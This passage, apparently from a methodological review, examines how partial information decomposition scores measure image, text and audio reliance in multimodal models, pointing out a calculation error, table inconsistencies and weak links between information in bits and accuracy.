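
For the dress, the utensil and the surfer, the printed score equals redundancy divided by the sum of redundancy and text-unique information, so it gives no information about the image. A program that read its columns one place too far to the left would produce exactly this error.

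The same error appears not to have affected at least one of the main results. For SmolVLM on ScienceQA, the component ranges that Amit and colleagues report across layers allow a text share of 45% to 64% under the paper's formula and 15% to 30% under the mistaken one. The published value is 53.3%. They report no components for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, so readers can't check its 57.9% in the same way.

They also compared four ways of combining the modalities:

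| Fusion method | Image share | Text share |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention from image to text | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Cross-attention from text to image | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| Concatenation | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Both directions | 54.7% | 45.3% |

Changing the direction of attention shifts the image share by 17 points, far more than any of the damaged inputs did. The score therefore responds to the architecture, but nobody knows the correct share for any of the four designs. Amit and colleagues recommend concatenation and two-way fusion as more balanced, yet two-way fusion differs from image-to-text attention by only 0.6 points. The effect doesn't carry over to complete models. On GQA, the text share is 54.6% for BLIP, which uses cross-attention, and 56.4% and 57.9% for PaliGemma2 and LLaVA-1.5, which use concatenation.

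### Blocking attention

Wu and colleagues believe that late language-unique information is largely visual evidence that attention has moved into the question positions. To test this, they blocked attention from image to question positions in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise.

| Task | Language-unique, normal → blocked (bits) | Vision-unique, normal → blocked (bits) | Synergy, normal → blocked (bits) |
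|---|---|---|---|
| Choose relation | 21.48 → 23.14 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 1.07 |
| Logical selection | 14.09 → 14.63 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Query attribute | 27.98 → 30.63 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.25 |
| Compare attributes | 23.23 → 23.14 | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| Choose attribute | 13.73 → 13.27 | 2.33 → 2.47 | 1.85 → 1.76 |
| Choose category | 14.17 → 13.79 | 5.20 → 5.43 | 3.50 → 3.37 |

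All three predictions held for only two tasks, relations and logical selection. Most changes in vision-unique information and synergy are small compared with the inconsistencies between the paper's tables. On the task of choosing a category, the normal model's synergy is 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 in another. That 0.20-bit difference is larger than the rise in vision-unique information on either relations or logical selection.

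Their explanation also implies that language-unique information should fall, though they did not list this as a prediction. In the lamp example, blocking the attention would leave the question positions with only the question. Language-unique information would drop from 1 bit to 0, and that bit would become synergy. In the experiment, language-unique information fell by at most 3.3% and rose by up to 9.5%. On the relation task, the late rise in language-unique information also appeared in the blocked model.

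Most of the language-unique score therefore doesn't seem to depend on visual evidence entering the question positions. Part of it could come from the question's wording, such as the answers it names. But the wording is present from the first layer, so it can't easily explain a rise that begins around layer 19. The rise could also come from a change in how well the Gaussian formula fits the late layers.

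This argument is weaker if the target is the model's logit rather than the label. Blocking attention changes the logit too, and a model that can't combine the picture with the question may answer mostly from the text. A high estimate of language-unique information would then be correct for the blocked model. Using fixed labels and reporting the blocked model's accuracy would help distinguish these cases.

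### Removing an input and measuring accuracy

Accuracy is a better outside check because measuring it doesn't involve the estimator. Xiu and colleagues removed the image and compared each model's loss of accuracy with its synergy. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation was 0.81 on MMBench, 0.74 on POPE, 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA.

This is fairly good evidence that their synergy score ranks models by how much they rely on the image, at least on the first two benchmarks. It doesn't confirm that the information being scored is synergy, because in their setup the score includes nearly everything the image adds. GeoPID's synergy score has the same limitation, because the method's undivided measure tracks the accuracy lost without the image almost as well as the synergy score does.

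The way Xiu and colleagues score answers may also strengthen the correlation, because they count an answer as correct only if its first token is the right letter. A model that replies in full sentences, as InstructBLIP and Fuyu tend to do, can score near zero even with the image, so it has little accuracy to lose when the image is removed. Such a model may also put little probability on the letters, in which case the confidence threshold makes its predictions uniform and its synergy falls towards zero. Repeating the analysis without the models that ignore the format would show how much they affect the correlation.

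The audio results of Fang and colleagues show that information in bits can be only loosely related to accuracy. Removing the audio should remove both the audio-unique information and the synergy, so the table gives their sum alongside the accuracy lost without audio.

| Model | Questions | Audio-unique plus synergy (bits) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | Audio-focused | 0.79 | 26.2 |
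| VITA-1.5 7B | Audio and video | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Audio-focused | 0.79 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Audio and video | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Audio-focused | 0.95 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Audio and video | 0.97 | 4.0 |

For each model, the two kinds of question have almost the same number of bits, but the loss of accuracy differs by a factor of 3 to 16. One explanation is that the bits describe the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. On questions that need both streams, the audio may often change the answer without making it more accurate. Errors in the estimates could also produce this mismatch. Measuring how often the answer changes when the audio is removed would help distinguish these explanations, because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.
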